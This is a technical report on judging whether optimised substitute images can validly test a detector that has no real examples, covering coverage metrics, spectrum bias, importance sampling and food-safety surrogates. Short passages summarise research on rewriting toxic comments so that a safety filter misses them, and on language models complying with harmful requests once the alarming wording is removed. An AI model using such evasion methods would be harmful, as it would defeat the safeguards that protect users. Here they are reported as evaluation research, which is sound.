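Optimisation does not favour varied inputs if the score rewards only the strength of the response. In the earlier example with two numbers, glow and ash, and a penalty weight of 0.5, every step halves the distance to (2, 1), wherever the search begins. A thousand random starts therefore produce nearly identical inputs. Even a daylight eruption with no glow, starting at (0, 3), moves to (1.75, 1.25) after three steps and loses most of what made it unusual.

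Real networks have many peaks, so searches from different starting points can produce different pictures, but they tend to find the broadest and steepest peaks repeatedly. *Feature Visualization* warns that even a genuine optimised example may show only one "facet" of what a unit responds to.

A search can also blend several kinds of example into one picture. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) describe a grocery-store unit that must respond to both rows of produce and a storefront. Earlier methods did not account for this and produced inappropriate mixtures of colours, scales and parts of objects. An eruption search might combine a daylight ash column with the glow of night-time lava.

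### Making the collection more varied

Engineers can optimise several pictures together and add a diversity term, which rewards differences between them. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit that seemed to respond to dogs' faces until a diversity term produced pictures without eyes. The unit turned out to respond mostly to the texture of fur, and real photographs confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. But a diversity term can add unrelated details or make the pictures differ in unnatural ways.

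The two-number example shows why. Suppose the engineers optimise two inputs at once, with the same penalty, and add a reward of μ times the squared distance between them. If μ is below 0.25, the penalty outweighs the reward and both inputs still end at (2, 1). Above 0.25, the reward outweighs the penalty and the inputs move apart without limit, in a direction that depends only on where they started. The engineers could cap the reward, but it would still favour any difference, whether or not real eruptions differ in that way.

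Another remedy is to give each search its own target. Vogt, in seminar slides on feature visualisation, lists the centres of clusters within a category as possible targets, but finding those clusters requires real examples. The volcano company could instead sort its written passages into kinds and use a description of each as a target. This would cover lava at night and distant ash clouds, but probably not camera shake or compression noise, which people rarely mention when they write about eruptions. The number of targets also grows quickly. Five subtypes, four styles, six recording conditions and five contexts make 600 combinations, and with ten substitutes for each, people would have to check 6,000 pictures.

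Varied starting pictures can supply some of what descriptions omit. The engineers could begin with ordinary mountain photographs taken at night, through car windows or on cheap phones, and stop each search early enough to preserve those conditions. But the search might still add the same ash column to every picture, so a tester who counted backgrounds could overestimate how many kinds of eruption the collection contains.

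### Searching for kinds that nobody listed

All these remedies depend on someone knowing which kinds to include, or on the search finding them by chance. In *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024) measured how often automated methods find new kinds of failure by themselves. They used toxic online forum comments that people had sorted into identity attacks, insults, threats, obscenity and sexually explicit content.

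The researchers held out one type at a time and used each method to rewrite 25 comments of the other types. A rewrite counted as a full success if it belonged to the held-out type and Perspective, a widely used toxicity filter, did not flag it. The methods included replacing words with synonyms, rewriting with a small language model called Polyjuice, and Discover-Adapt, which uses the much larger model PaLM 2 to name a kind of toxicity and then rewrite the comment toward that kind.

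No method achieved full success in more than 6 per cent of its outputs for any type. The results for identity attacks were typical:

| Method | Missed by the filter | Of the held-out type | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 6.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Polyjuice | 43.6% | 7.4% | 2.8% |
| Discover-Adapt | 21.6% | 26.0% | 5.0% |

Polyjuice often got past the filter, but mostly with variations on the types it had started from. If getting past the filter and being a new type were independent, Discover-Adapt would have achieved both in about 5.6 per cent of cases (0.216 × 0.26), close to the 5.0 per cent observed. For obscene comments the same calculation gives 5.7 per cent, but only 1.2 per cent achieved both, probably because obscene words are easy for a filter to spot.

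The exact rates are uncertain. PaLM 2 also classified the outputs by type, and it was only 76 to 86 per cent accurate on comments labelled by people, so its errors could easily outnumber the full successes. Rewriting can also remove whatever made a comment toxic, in which case letting it through was correct. Newer language models would probably do better than PaLM 2.

Asking for a broad list of kinds helped. Identity attacks made up 13.4 per cent of the rewritten comments when PaLM 2 named types of toxicity it identified in the comment itself, and 26 per cent when it listed 25 types found on forums and the researchers sampled five of them. A tester could ask a language model to list kinds of eruption picture and make a target for each. However, Lal and colleagues could count discoveries of the held-out type because they already knew what it was, whereas a tester would not know which kinds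 were missing from the list.

### Neuron coverage and surprise coverage

Software engineers have tried to measure variety from inside the network, without listing kinds at all. They borrowed the idea from code coverage, the share of a program's instructions that a set of tests runs. Neuron coverage is the corresponding share of a network's neurons, the individual units that compute its activations:

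neuron coverage = (neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold) / (all neurons)

Neuron coverage depends on the activation threshold. In an example from *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), one input covers four of a network's six neurons, or 67 per cent, at a threshold of 0 but only one, or 17 per cent, at 0.75. High coverage can also be very easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100 per cent. Finer versions of the measure count how many sections of each neuron's normal range the inputs reach, or how many neurons they push outside that range.

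Surprise coverage is based on how much an input's activations differ from those of the training data. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) explains that the measure divides the range of surprise values into equal buckets and reports the share of buckets containing at least one test input. With ten buckets from 0 to 100, substitutes scoring 12, 15 and 18 cover only one bucket. Adding a picture of static that scores 95 doubles the coverage, although it shows no eruption. A night-time lava flow and a blurred ash cloud that both score 15 cover only one bucket between them, although the detector may respond to them very differently.

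Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, found that invalid inputs inflate neuron coverage. They ran three test generators on eight networks that read handwritten digits or house numbers, and used an autoencoder to decide which of the generated images were valid. On average, 42 per cent were invalid. In 72 per cent of comparisons, across four versions of neuron coverage, the invalid images covered at least as much of the network as the valid ones. In one network, 100 valid images covered 36 of the 52 neurons (69.2 per cent), and adding 100 invalid images raised this to 42 (80.8 per cent).

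The 42 per cent figure may be too high, because Riccio and Tonella later found that an autoencoder check of this kind rejected many digits people could read. Even so, images unlike anything in the training data clearly raised coverage. Such images activate many of the same neurons as valid ones, so neuron coverage does not show whether an input is valid.

As a remedy, Dola and colleagues also added the autoencoder's estimate of how probable an image is to the score that the generator maximises. The generator then produced 5.6 times as many valid digits and 1.6 times as many valid house numbers, with neuron coverage at least as high as before. However, they used the same autoencoder to guide the search and to judge the results.

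Pursuing neuron coverage can make a test set worse. Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 test sets, with more than 200,000 images, by adding a reward for neuron coverage to two standard methods of attacking a network. They examined 64 correlations between coverage and each of three qualities. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with the attacks' success in only 2 cases and a negative correlation in 33. Its correlation with the naturalness of the images was strongly positive in 1 case and negative in 44. Higher coverage was also linked to less balanced predictions in 21 cases, because some categories activate more neurons and the search drifts towards them. An eruption search with the same reward might drift towards whichever kind of eruption activates the most neurons.

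*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests why earlier work linked high coverage to finding faults. Inputs designed to fool a network appear throughout the finely divided space that these measures use, while natural inputs occupy little of it. The test generators probably found faults because they searched for them, not because they achieved high coverage.

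Newer measures have not settled this. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) proposed neural coverage (NLC), which measures how widely each layer's outputs spread and how they vary together. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) point out that adding tests can lower this value. For example, if two inputs give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding inputs that give 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring any input that does not raise the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same set of images changed the value by up to 10.42 per cent.

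Kim and colleagues also argue that coverage, diversity and the ability to find faults are different. A test set can be varied but contain only strange cases, leaving ordinary ones untested. *Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) adds that researchers seem to have studied surprise coverage only on deliberate attacks, which represent everyday inputs poorly. Both families of measures are still used, and *ADEPT* (2026), a toolkit for judging test sets, includes them.

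One of Kim and colleagues' experiments suggests how a tester might detect that substitutes have collapsed onto one pattern. They made 10,000 noisy copies from 100 images, to match the size of the full test set, and compared the two sets' histograms of neuron outputs. When the 100 images were chosen at random, the difference was tiny. When they all came from one cluster of similar images, it was about 200 times larger. However, this comparison required the full set of real images.

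### Comparing substitutes with real examples

People who build image generators face a similar problem, because a generator can produce convincing pictures while leaving out much of what its training data contained. Their usual measures turn every real and generated picture into a list of numbers and check which ones lie close together. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, define coverage in this way. They draw a ball around each real picture, just large enough to reach its *k*-th nearest real neighbour, and count the balls that contain a generated picture:

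coverage = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[at least one Yⱼ lies in B(Xᵢ, rᵢ)]

Here X₁ to X_N are the real pictures, the Yⱼ are the generated ones, and B(Xᵢ, rᵢ) is the ball around Xᵢ with radius rᵢ. The expression in square brackets counts as 1 if true and 0 if false.

A small example shows how coverage differs from three related measures. Suppose we describe each picture with one number. The real eruption pictures are at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and *k* is 2. One substitute is at 2.5, and four pieces of static are at 30, 31, 32 and 33.

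| Measure | What it calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of substitutes inside at least one real picture's ball | 20% |
| Density | Number of real balls each substitute falls in, added up and divided by *k* times the number of substitutes | 0.4 |
| Recall | Share of real pictures inside at least one substitute's ball | 100% |
| Coverage | Share of real pictures whose ball contains at least one substitute | 80% |

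Recall here describes a collection of pictures, not a detector. It reaches 100 per cent because the good substitute is so far from the static that its ball is large enough to contain every real picture. Naeem and colleagues avoid this by drawing the balls around the real pictures instead. Only one of the five substitutes is any good, but it lies inside four of the five balls, so coverage is still 80 per cent.

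*CADMA* (2026) corrects for this by matching each generated picture to at most one real picture, which reduces the score in the example to 20 per cent. In a test on ordinary photographs, *CADMA* gradually replaced nine of ten categories with more pictures from the tenth. The original coverage measure was wrong by 0.239 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the corrected one by 0.039. The method also showed that an actual image generator produced too many red cars and no pictures resembling some of the real roosters.

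In *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) instead count how many generated pictures fall in the ball around each real picture, up to a limit of *k*, and calibrate the total. A score of 0.7 means the collection covers the real data as well as one with 70 per cent good samples and 30 per cent useless ones. The score's average error in the same test was 0.051.

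Most of these measures have deeper problems. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed*, ran simple tests on six pairs of them, using artificial data, and every measure failed many. None reliably showed whether a collection was good in absolute terms, rather than just better than another. In one test, the real and generated data differed greatly in one dimension but matched in many others, and every measure failed because the matching dimensions masked the difference. A collection of sharp substitutes might similarly score well against blurred real pictures. Scores also changed with the number of real examples, in many cases even at around 10,000. *GICDM* (2026) identifies a further distortion called hubness, in which a few points are close neighbours of many others.

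A more basic difficulty is that all these measures compare the substitutes with real pictures, and the volcano company has none. Naeem and colleagues recommend using 10,000 real pictures and setting *k* to 5, so that a perfect generator scores about 97 per cent. The company could use the embeddings of its written passages instead, but the distances would mean little because of the modality gap.

A few real pictures would not help much. With ten pictures and *k* at 5, each ball reaches the fifth nearest of the other nine, so it covers roughly half the collection and a substitute can easily fall inside several. Ten randomly drawn pictures also have about a 60 per cent chance of including none from a kind that makes up 5 per cent of uploads, such as photographs of screens. In that case, substitutes that left out that kind could still score 100 per cent.

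## What a pass on substitutes says about missed real examples

Suppose the volcano company has 300 substitutes that plainly show eruptions of many kinds, and its detector flags every one. What the engineers can conclude about the detector's performance on real eruption pictures depends on how they chose the substitutes, especially whether they used the detector's own score.

### Passing by construction

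If the engineers optimise every picture until the probe's own score is far above its threshold, the probe is bound to fire. A probe that catches nearly all real eruptions and one that catches one in ten would both fire on every picture, because the search adjusts the pixels for each probe until it fires. At most, the test confirms that the pictures still trigger the probe after the upload system has resized and compressed them.

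Suppose the probe's scores for real eruption pictures follow a bell curve with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the probe fires at 1 or above. It then misses about 16 per cent of real eruption pictures. The engineers stop each search once the score passes 4, a level that only about 2 per cent of real eruption pictures reach. The probe fires on every substitute found this way, so the test gives a miss rate of zero instead of 16 per cent.

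Statisticians have a shortcut for tests with no failures, called the rule of three. If a detector catches all of *n* independently drawn examples, the highest miss rate *m* that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that would produce it 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons reporting operations without a single complication, and gave it for samples of more than 30. If a test misses none of 300 substitutes, the rule gives an upper limit of 1 per cent on its miss rate for such substitutes.

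The calculation is correct, but the limit applies only to pictures that this search produces when it stops at this score. The miss rate on real pictures is still 16 per cent. With 30,000 substitutes, the limit would fall to 0.01 per cent, and the company would be even more confident in the wrong conclusion. A random sample of 300 real pictures would have contained about 48 misses.

The rule also assumes that the examples are independent. If the 300 substitutes came from ten targets, and the detector treated all 30 from each target identically because they were so alike, the tester would have only ten independent observations. The upper limit would then be about 26 per cent, even for substitutes made in the same way.

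### When the detector is independent of the source model

The test is less circular if the engineers optimise the pictures against a different model. Suppose this source model's eruption scores for real pictures also have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the engineers again stop at 4. The result now depends on the correlation ρ between the two models' scores among real eruption pictures. If the scores follow a joint bell curve, and the detector treats an optimised picture as it would treat a real one with the same source score, then the detector's scores for the substitutes have

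mean 2 + 2ρ and standard deviation √(1 − ρ²)

The detector still fires at 1, which gives these miss rates:

| Correlation between the two scores | Miss rate measured on substitutes | Miss rate on real pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.25 | 6.1% | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 15.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.008% | 15.9% |
| 1 (same score) | 0% | 15.9% |

With no correlation between the two models, the substitutes give the right miss rate, because the source model's score indicates that a picture shows an eruption but not how easily the detector will recognise it. A correlation of only 0.5 makes the miss rate look about 15 times lower than it is. Two real models are unlikely to be fully independent, since haze or blur that makes an eruption hard for one to recognise will often do the same for the other.

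Much of the error comes from stopping at such a high score. If the engineers stopped at 2, the average for real pictures, the measured miss rate at a correlation of 0.5 would be 12.4 per cent. But they would need to know that average, which a company without eruption pictures does not know.

The assumption that the detector treats optimised pictures like real ones is also doubtful. Many optimised pictures have little effect on other models, which would raise the measured miss rate. Using an independent source model therefore avoids the circularity, but the tester may not know whether the measured rate is too low or too high.

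### Clear-cut cases in medicine and AI safety

Medical researchers have measured how much a test's accuracy depends on choosing easy cases. A study of a new diagnostic test may compare obviously ill people with healthy volunteers, although doctors will use the test on patients whose condition is in doubt. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the two groups as "the sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy". Including the very sick makes the test look better at catching the disease, and including the very healthy makes false alarms look rarer. According to the review, this effect, called spectrum bias, can also inflate the measured performance of medical AI.

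In *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999) examined 184 studies of 218 tests. They measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in someone with the disease divided by the odds in someone without it. The ratio was about three times as high in studies that recruited patients and controls separately as in studies that used an ordinary clinical population (95 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5).

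A threefold difference can hide many misses. A detector with 94 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate has an odds ratio of

(0.94 / 0.06) / (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 298

Dividing this by three gives about 99. If the false-alarm rate stays at 5 per cent, recall falls to 84 per cent, so the miss rate rises from 6 to 16 per cent. We can't use the medical average to correct a result for an eruption detector, but it shows that the choice of cases can matter as much as the quality of the test.

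A closer parallel to optimised substitutes is the work of police examiners who judge whether people have taken drugs. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* discusses a laboratory experiment in which people took the same drugs at different doses. The examiners were less accurate at the lower dose for every drug tested this way. The experiment's highlighted accuracy figures came from doses three and six times the usual prescription. A picture optimised to a score of 4 is much like a high dose, in that it shows strong signs of an eruption.

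Spectrum bias does not always show up. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* pooled studies of a tuberculosis test, then excluded the four that had recruited controls not suspected of having the disease. Overall accuracy barely changed. However, the five remaining studies put the share of cases caught between 59 and 92 per cent, so a moderate bias could have gone unnoticed. Excluding studies because of their controls is also mainly a check on false alarms, whereas the worry about substitutes is that the positive cases are too easy to catch.

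Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found a similar problem in AI safety. They studied AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests for testing whether language models refuse. The requests rely heavily on openly alarming words and phrases, which real attackers have good reason to avoid. All ten models in the study had looked reasonably safe on the original requests but complied with most of them once that wording was removed. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because a language model judged the answers and the rewording may have changed what some requests meant. But the effect was far too large to come from a few errors in judging or rewording.

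The wording of those requests made the harm so obvious that refusing was easy. An optimiser that maximises a model's score for harm would make it even more obvious. Golchin and Wetter also found that more than 45 per cent of AdvBench's 520 requests were near-copies of others, so a model that refuses all 520 has passed far fewer than 520 separate tests.

### Weighting failures by how common they are

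A test set doesn't have to resemble real uploads if the tester knows exactly how it differs from them. Importance sampling is a standard method for correcting the difference. Write p(x) for the probability of an input *x* in real use and q(x) for its probability in the test set. The natural miss rate is then the average, over inputs drawn from the test set, of

(p(x) / q(x)) × miss(x)

where miss(x) is 1 if the detector misses the input and 0 if it doesn't.

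Suppose 80 per cent of real eruption pictures are sharp and 20 per cent are blurred, and the detector misses 5 per cent of the sharp ones and half of the blurred ones. Its true miss rate is therefore 14 per cent. A tester looking for faults makes 1,000 pictures, 200 sharp and 800 blurred.

| | Pictures in the test | Misses | Weight | Weighted misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 200 | 10 | 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 | 40 |
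| Blurred | 800 | 400 | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 410 | | 140 |

The raw miss rate is 41 per cent, but the weighted one is 140 out of 1,000, or 14 per cent, which is correct.

The weighted estimate works only if the test set includes some of every kind of input that the detector misses in real use. A test set of substitutes that score above 4 includes none of them, because all the real misses score below 1. The weighted estimate is therefore zero whatever the weights are.

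Including a few substitutes from the region below 1, where 15.9 per cent of real pictures lie, is hardly better. Suppose one substitute in 10,000 falls there. Each one then needs a weight of about 1,590. A set of 300 substitutes has a 97 per cent chance of containing none, which gives an estimate of zero. If it contains one, the estimate is 1,590 divided by 300, a miss rate of 530 per cent. The average over many repeated tests would be correct, but any single test would be useless.

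In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) showed that the method can work when its conditions hold. They estimated how often random inputs would make a small language model choose a particular next word or word fragment. They picked outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and found the true values by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. The methods they tested could run the model only 65,536 times. With so few runs, ordinary sampling almost always finds nothing, and Wu and Hilton note that a result of zero doesn't show whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. The two importance sampling methods gave the best estimates.

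One of those methods adapts an optimiser that other researchers had built to find attacks on language models. Instead of always moving towards a higher score, it takes random steps and accepts or rejects each one, so that in the long run it visits inputs in proportion to

p(x) × exp(s(x) / T)

where *s* is the score and *T* is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature keeps the search near the highest scores, and a high one keeps it close to natural inputs. Wu and Hilton note that any method of searching for failures can be turned into a way of estimating their frequency, as long as the ratios p(x)/q(x) can be calculated.

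A tester who wanted to estimate the eruption detector's miss rate would reverse the sign to favour low scores. In the bell-curve example, with a temperature of 1, this moves the average score from 2 to 1 and leaves the spread unchanged, so half of the pictures are misses. Each picture has a weight of exp(s − 1.5), so a miss with a score of 0 counts as 0.22 of a picture, and the weighted average returns the original miss rate of 15.9 per cent. A search that helps to estimate the miss rate therefore looks for real-looking eruptions that are hard for the detector to recognise, while the usual search for substitutes looks for the easiest ones.

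The volcano company can't apply this method because it doesn't know p(x). Wu and Hilton built their inputs from independently drawn pieces of text, so the probability of each input was the product of the pieces' probabilities. They suggest using a generative model to define more realistic distributions, but one trained on ordinary photographs would model the distribution of ordinary photographs, not of the eruption pictures that users upload. An ordinary gradient search doesn't supply a usable q(x) either.

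Newer methods work for rarer events but need the same information. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a language model gives a certain kind of answer to a fixed prompt, even if that happens only once in a billion times. The method changes the model's parameters until such answers become common, samples from the changed model and then reweights the samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) similarly samples from a less safe model. Both methods can calculate the sample weights because a language model assigns an exact probability to every text it might write, but no comparable probabilities exist for what users upload.

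Yang and colleagues call the missing-region problem under-coverage. They warn that an altered model can produce the event far more often and still give a useless estimate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) revisited Wu and Hilton's task and found that, for the rarest outputs, importance sampling often fails to find any triggering input and returns zero.

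A tester can also choose an artificial distribution of prompts and report how often a behaviour occurs under it. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) turn random numbers into prompts by a fixed procedure and estimate how often the prompts make a model produce extremely long or repetitive answers. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 evaluations for an estimate. They describe the results as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

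The volcano company could likewise compare two versions of a detector on equal terms if it used the same procedure each time to make substitutes. The result might still depend on that procedure, since Eshra and colleagues found that their estimates varied substantially with the prompt distribution.

### Harmless microbes and the matching rule

Food companies have a well-developed solution to a similar problem. Almond processors in California must show that their equipment kills at least 99.99 per cent of *Salmonella* (a 4-log reduction), but they can't release *Salmonella* in a factory to test this. The Almond Board of California's *Guidelines for Using Enterococcus faecium NRRL B-2354 as a Surrogate Microorganism* (2026) describe how to use a harmless bacterium instead. A laboratory coats almonds with it, sends them through the equipment and counts the surviving bacteria. If the harmless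 bacterium is at least as hard to kill as *Salmonella*, a 4-log reduction in the harmless bacterium implies at least a 4-log reduction in *Salmonella*.

The guidelines require this condition to be checked. Before a company uses the bacterium to test a new kind of process, someone must compare its resistance with that of *Salmonella* on almonds in that process. The laboratory must also test every batch by heating coated almonds at 138°C for 15 minutes, and a batch can't be used if the number of live bacteria falls by 2.5 log or more. Engineers who make optimised substitutes usually do the opposite, discarding the pictures that score too low and keeping the ones that are easiest to detect.

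The processor also places the samples at the coldest points in the equipment and runs the equipment under milder conditions than in normal production. Testers could build in a similar margin by raising the detector's threshold during the test. But at a threshold of 3, the detector would miss 84 per cent of real eruption pictures and still detect every substitute that scores above 4.

An organism's resistance depends on the food and the treatment. A table by Theofel, Yada and Harris (2019), in *Surrogate Organisms for Low Moisture Foods*, shows that *Enterococcus faecium* survived heat better than *Salmonella* in wheat flour. A yeast survived less well than *Salmonella*, so killing the yeast would have been weak evidence that the *Salmonella* was dead. *A Risk‐Based Framework for Ranking Microbiological Hazards and Identifying Mitigation Strategies* lists a vacuum steam experiment in which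 *Enterococcus faecium* was a suitable surrogate on black peppercorns but not on cumin seeds.

The same review reports that chlorine dioxide gas reduced this surrogate by 4.1 log on basil leaves, but *Salmonella* by only 3.6 log. The experimenters still considered the surrogate suitable, and the difference may be within measurement error. But if the figures are accurate, a company that needed a 4-log reduction would have approved the process based on the surrogate, even though it fell short for *Salmonella*.

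The property that matters can also change altogether. *A simulation model to quantify the efficacy of dry cleaning interventions* examines the wiping and brushing of machines that handle milk powder, where the relevant property is how easily bacteria move between surfaces, not how well they survive heat. The microbe that behaved most like *Salmonella* differed between cleaning scenarios. Similarly, a substitute that is hard enough for one eruption detector may be far too easy for another.

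The same reasoning gives a rule for detectors. A test on substitutes puts an upper limit *u* on the miss rate for substitutes. The limit carries over to real content only if

miss rate on real content ≤ miss rate on substitutes ≤ u

A pass is reassuring only if the substitutes are valid and at least as hard to detect as real content. Static, for example, is very hard to detect as an eruption, but it isn't a valid substitute because it doesn't show one.

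Substitutes need to do more than match the average difficulty of real examples. The table compares real eruption pictures with four sets of substitutes, for a detector that fires at 1.

| Pictures | Mean score | Standard deviation | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real eruptions | 2 | 1 | 15.9% |
| Substitutes, much easier | 4 | 0.5 | Almost 0% |
| Substitutes, equally hard on average | 2 | 0.25 | 0.003% |
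| Substitutes, harder on average but alike | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.3% |
| Substitutes, harder on average and varied | 1.5 | 1 | 30.9% |

Only the last set gives a safe upper limit. The pictures in the set above it are harder on average than real ones, but the detector misses far fewer of them, because misses come from unusually low scores and this set has few. Similarly, according to the study of milk-powder machines, a surrogate should match the variability of the pathogen's response as well as its resistance.

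Substitutes that are too hard also cause problems, because a company that measured 30.9 per cent might delay a detector that is twice as good as it looks. Parulekar and Liu argue that the best way to estimate a rare failure depends on which error is worse, since a low estimate can hide a real danger and a high estimate can waste effort on a minor danger. When they penalised low estimates heavily, a method that tended to overestimate scored better than a more accurate one. A team deciding whether to launch image uploads may reasonably prefer substitutes that are somewhat too hard.

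Food scientists can check the matching rule because some laboratories are allowed to handle *Salmonella* and can heat both microbes side by side. The volcano company can't do this with eruptions. It could try its method on a category with plenty of real pictures, but would then have to assume that eruptions behave the same way.

### Misses and passes are unequal evidence

Three hundred successes can't prove that the detector catches every eruption, but one unflagged picture that plainly shows an eruption disproves it, whatever the matching rule.

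Every realistic detector misses something, and the number of misses a search finds mostly reflects how long it ran. Similarly, Yang and colleagues point out that finding an attack that makes a language model fail does not establish how often that failure happens. The missed pictures are still useful to the engineers if they show what the failures have in common. But if they all contain a texture that only an optimiser produces, fixing the fault may not help with any real upload.

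A pass can also carry real weight if the test had a good chance of finding a fault. Suppose that half of all newly built detectors have a serious fault, and that a certain search finds the fault in 80 per cent of the detectors that have one. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the detector is faulty falls from 50 per cent to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

If the search finds 10 per cent of faults, the chance falls only to 47 per cent. A search that aims for high scores is probably closer to this case, because it avoids the pictures most likely to be missed. The engineers could estimate a search's success rate by planting faults in copies of the detector and counting how many the search finds, although planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

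A pass loses most of its value once the engineers have trained the detector on the pictures it missed. The retrained detector will probably catch those pictures even if it has learned only to recognise the marks the optimiser left on them, so the test is circular again. To find out whether the training helped with eruptions in general, the engineers would need new substitutes, preferably from a different source model and a different kind of search.

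## How to check substitutes against natural examples

Finding out whether substitutes are as hard to detect as real pictures requires comparing the two. The volcano company has no eruption pictures, but it can apply the same recipe to geysers or wildfires, which are legal to photograph, and compare the results with thousands of real photographs. In this report, a "calibration category" means a category used this way. The full comparison takes a lot of resources, so it makes sense to run some less demanding checks first and drop any recipe that fails them.

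### Four cheaper checks

The simplest check is to have people label the pictures without knowing the intended category. The testers mix geyser substitutes with real geyser photographs and near misses such as fountains and factory steam, then ask what each picture shows. "Nothing recognisable" must be a possible answer. Answers for the real photographs give a baseline for how often people disagree. If people recognise 97 per cent of the real geysers but only 70 per cent of the substitutes, the recipe fails. The testers could keep only the recognised substitutes, but those may also be the easiest for a detector.

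Passing this check doesn't show that a substitute is as difficult as a natural example. *SHELF* (2026) cites an experiment in which Gill and colleagues used a language model to write new versions of two reading-comprehension tests. The new questions were valid under the annotation guidelines, but they were easier for models than the originals written by people.

The next check compares activations layer by layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories. The layer that the probe uses matters most. Real geyser photographs also vary, so the testers need to record how much. They might fail a recipe if most of its substitutes are less typical at that layer than 95 per cent of real geyser photographs. The optimised images for Inception-V1 would fail, because they stayed close to 0 through most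 of the network. Substitutes that pass can still differ from real photographs in the few units that the detector depends on.

To look for such a difference, the testers can disable the components that real examples rely on. They use half of the real geyser photographs to find the units whose removal lowers the detector's score most, then disable those units and test the detector on the other half and on the substitutes. If recall falls from 90 to 30 per cent on the photographs but only from 95 to 90 per cent on the substitutes, the substitutes are triggering the detector through other units. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen units shows how much of the fall is general damage. Setting each disabled unit to its average value is safer than setting it to zero, because zero may itself be an unnatural state. Even if both sets lose the same amount of recall, they may behave differently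 in another context, such as when a question accompanies the upload.

In the last of the less demanding checks, the testers run the real geyser pictures and the substitutes through several models that were not used in the optimisation, preferably with different designs and training data. If these models recognise nearly all the real geysers but few of the substitutes, the recipe probably exploits quirks of the source model. If they recognise both, the recipe passes, although its substitutes could still be much easier to recognise than real pictures.

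The layer comparison and the disabling test need real examples, so the company can run them only on calibration categories. If the law allows the company to make eruption substitutes, it can label them and try them on other models directly.

### Testing many detectors on both sets

A calibration category fairly tests the recipe only if the testers treat the category as scarce. If the eruption target will come from written passages, the geyser target must too, even though the company has plenty of geyser photographs. The source model, penalty, stopping rule and human filter must also stay the same. Testers can use calibration categories to choose settings such as the penalty weight λ, which they would otherwise have to guess. But they should choose the settings on some categories and judge the recipe on others, or they will overestimate how well it works.

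The testers then run many detectors on both the real photographs and the substitutes. Suppose four geyser detectors give these results:

| Detector | Missed, real photographs | Missed, substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 1% |
| B | 10% | 3% |
| C | 11% | 2% |
| D | 30% | 8% |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.99, yet the substitutes make every detector look between three and six times better than it is. Correlation measures only how closely the points follow a straight line, and it can be high for a rising line of any slope or intercept.

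The ranking is nearly right. The substitutes put B and C in the wrong order, but those two differ by only one point on real photographs, so choosing the wrong one would do little harm. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) proposes a measure that takes this into account, the mean maximum rank violation. For each detector, the testers find every other detector that the substitutes rank on the wrong side of it, and note the largest real gap among those pairs. They then average these gaps over all *N* detectors:

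MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ| × 1[i and j in the wrong order]

where rᵢ is the real miss rate of detector *i*. In the table the gaps are 0, 1, 1 and 0, which gives 0.5 points. If the substitutes had swapped the results for A and D, the measure would be about 22 points. The company could use the substitutes in the table to choose a detector, but not to tell anyone how many geysers it misses.

Robotics researchers have seen the same pattern when testing control programs in simulation. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success rates were 7 to 14 points below the real ones in all but one case, but the simulation ranked three programs correctly on both tasks. Three programs are too few for much confidence, since a random ranking of three is right one time in six. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) also warns that correlation can be unstable when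 the programs' real performance is about equal. Testers should therefore include some deliberately poor detectors.

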